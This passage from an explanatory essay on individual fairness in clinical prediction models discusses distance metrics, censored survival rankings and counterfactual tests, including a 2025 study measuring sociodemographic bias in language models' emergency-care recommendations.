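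Cosine distance creates a further problem because it compares the direction of two lists of features and ignores their magnitude. Suppose the auditor rescales each feature so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A patient who is one standard deviation above average in age, body mass index and other illnesses then has the list (1, 1, 1), and a much older, heavier and sicker patient might have (3, 3, 3). The angle between these lists is zero, so the metric treats the patients as identical. Adding more features makes such exact matches less likely, but an auditor should still check some matched pairs by hand. *A Personalized Predictive Model* also uses cosine distance, partly because it is bounded and easy to interpret.

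Xu, Hwang and colleagues present the tool as a way to find cases for further investigation. They say that a gap may come from bias, a poor definition of similarity or a clinically appropriate difference, and that someone with medical knowledge has to decide which. They also warn that recorded illnesses may reflect unequal access to care. The number of chronic conditions in the care programme has the same weakness.

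### Ranking patients when some outcomes are unknown

Researchers who study survival often lose track of patients. If someone leaves a study alive after 200 days, the researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer. Statisticians call this censoring. The researchers can still tell that this patient outlived someone who died on day 100, but not whether the patient outlived someone who died on day 300. Dropping such patients can bias a model towards those whose outcomes are known.

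Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty*, propose a fairness measure that can use these incomplete records. They also want to avoid setting a scale for d. In their example of predicting which COVID-19 patients will become critically ill, a ten-year age difference matters little among patients under 25 but a lot among those over 65, so the same difference in age should not always allow the same gap in predicted risk.

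Their measure uses rankings instead. For each patient, it ranks the others once by similarity of features and again by similarity of predicted risk, with an adjustment for how well the predictions match the known order of survival. It then compares the two rankings, giving more weight to the patients near the top. A score of 1 means that the rankings agree. If three patients have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a given patient, and the model's predictions put them in the opposite order, the score is still 0.79. The score can fall much further in a large data set, where only the first few places count, often the first ten.

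SUPPORT, one of the four data sets in the experiments, covers 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, 32% of whom had censored outcomes. Zhang and colleagues added their measure to the Cox model, the standard method for predicting survival.

| Model | Fairness score | Pairs of patients ranked correctly by survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox model | 55.8% | 74.1% |
| Cox model with a Lipschitz penalty | 58.5% | 69.3% |
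| Cox model with the ranking measure | 72.2% | 74.3% |

The new model was fairer by this measure and no less accurate than the ordinary Cox model. But it was trained directly to improve the ranking score, so the comparison favours the ranking method over the Lipschitz penalty. An auditor who cared about how much predictions differ between similar patients would need a different test, since a ranking doesn't limit the size of those differences.

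The ranking also doesn't fully solve the problem with age. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with rescaled Euclidean distance, which treats a ten-year difference the same at any age. By age alone, a 45-year-old is closer to a 65-year-old than to a 20-year-old. But if the risk of critical illness is 1% for the 20-year-old, 2% for the 45-year-old and 10% for the 65-year-old, the 45-year-old's risk is much closer to the 20-year-old's. The measure would count predictions that reflect these risks as inconsistent, even though they may be correct. A metric based on risk would avoid this, but someone would first have to estimate the risks fairly.

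### Changing the patient's group

Many clinical tests of individual fairness compare a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient in another group, rather than with other patients. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, a 2025 study of an emergency department, requires a model's prediction to stay the same when a patient's recorded sex, race, ethnicity or insurance status changes. The implied metric puts the original and altered patients at distance 0. That seems right for insurance if the model helps to decide whom to see first, but it could hide real discrimination if the model only forecasts waiting times. If uninsured patients wait longer than insured patients with the same complaint, a forecast that ignores insurance will be too optimistic for the uninsured, and the hospital will be less likely to notice their longer waits.

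Pfohl and colleagues saw a problem with requiring equal predictions for every patient and their counterfactual twin. The attribute that differs between the two sometimes affects the outcome, and an accurate model has to reflect that. They proposed a weaker requirement, individual equalized counterfactual odds, under which the predictions must be equal only if the patient and the twin would have the same outcome. For example, if a woman and her male twin would both survive a hospital stay, the model must give them the same predicted risk of death. If she would survive but he would die, the model may give him a higher risk.

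They justify this by the harm errors cause. Underestimating a patient's risk may lead doctors to miss a serious illness, and overestimating it may lead to unnecessary treatment with side effects. Patients should not face more of either error because of their sex or race. When training a model, Pfohl and colleagues penalize the squared difference in log odds between each pair of twins with the same outcome. This penalizes a gap between risks of 10% and 20% about four times as heavily as one between 50% and 60%. That seems suitable for rare and serious events, where doubling a patient's estimated risk can change what a doctor does.

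Suppose a Black patient would die and a White twin would survive because the hospital treats Black patients worse. The weaker requirement allows the model to give the Black patient a higher risk of death. This does no harm if the hospital assigns more nurses to high-risk patients. But if it gives scarce beds to the people most likely to survive, past mistreatment becomes a reason to withhold care. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination can distort recorded outcomes, and that predicting them accurately may then make matters worse.

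Their method also relies on an assumed causal model. They applied it to deaths in hospital and long stays, using a neural network to infer the hidden background factors behind each patient's records and to generate the twin's records and outcome. They didn't guarantee that the inferred twins were correct, because observational data can't show whether they are. EquiLense avoids this problem by comparing real patients, but it may match people whose recorded features mean different things.

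With language models, a researcher can create the altered patient just by changing a few words in a case description. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no demographic label, and the other 31 described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or on a high income. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers, covering urgency, tests and treatment, among other things.

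The labels led models to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians thought appropriate. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended basic tests or none for those with lower incomes.

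This test, too, assumes that all versions of a case are at distance 0. That is easy to defend for income and scans, because a patient's income doesn't affect whether a scan would reveal a bleed in the brain. A sixfold increase in mental health assessments is also hard to justify from a label alone. The assumption is harder to defend for homelessness, because a doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight after an operation if the patient has nowhere clean to recover. Sending that patient home just because a housed patient would be sent home would be equal treatment, but the homeless patient would get worse care.

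Sex and age are often clinically relevant, but whether they should count in the metric can depend on the question. Suppose a researcher edits a description of a 30-year-old with severe abdominal pain, changing the patient from a man to a woman. The two versions should be at distance 0 for decisions about pain relief but far apart for decisions about a pregnancy test, where a model that gave both the same advice would be wrong. Changing a patient's age from 25 to 70 should also affect how urgently a model recommends tests for a heart attack.

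A hospital that tests a language model this way should set the distance separately for each attribute and each question, and ask clinicians to write down the reasons before they see the model's answers. It should also repeat each question many times, because the Lipschitz condition compares probabilities, and a model whose answers vary between runs may give different advice about two identical patients by chance.
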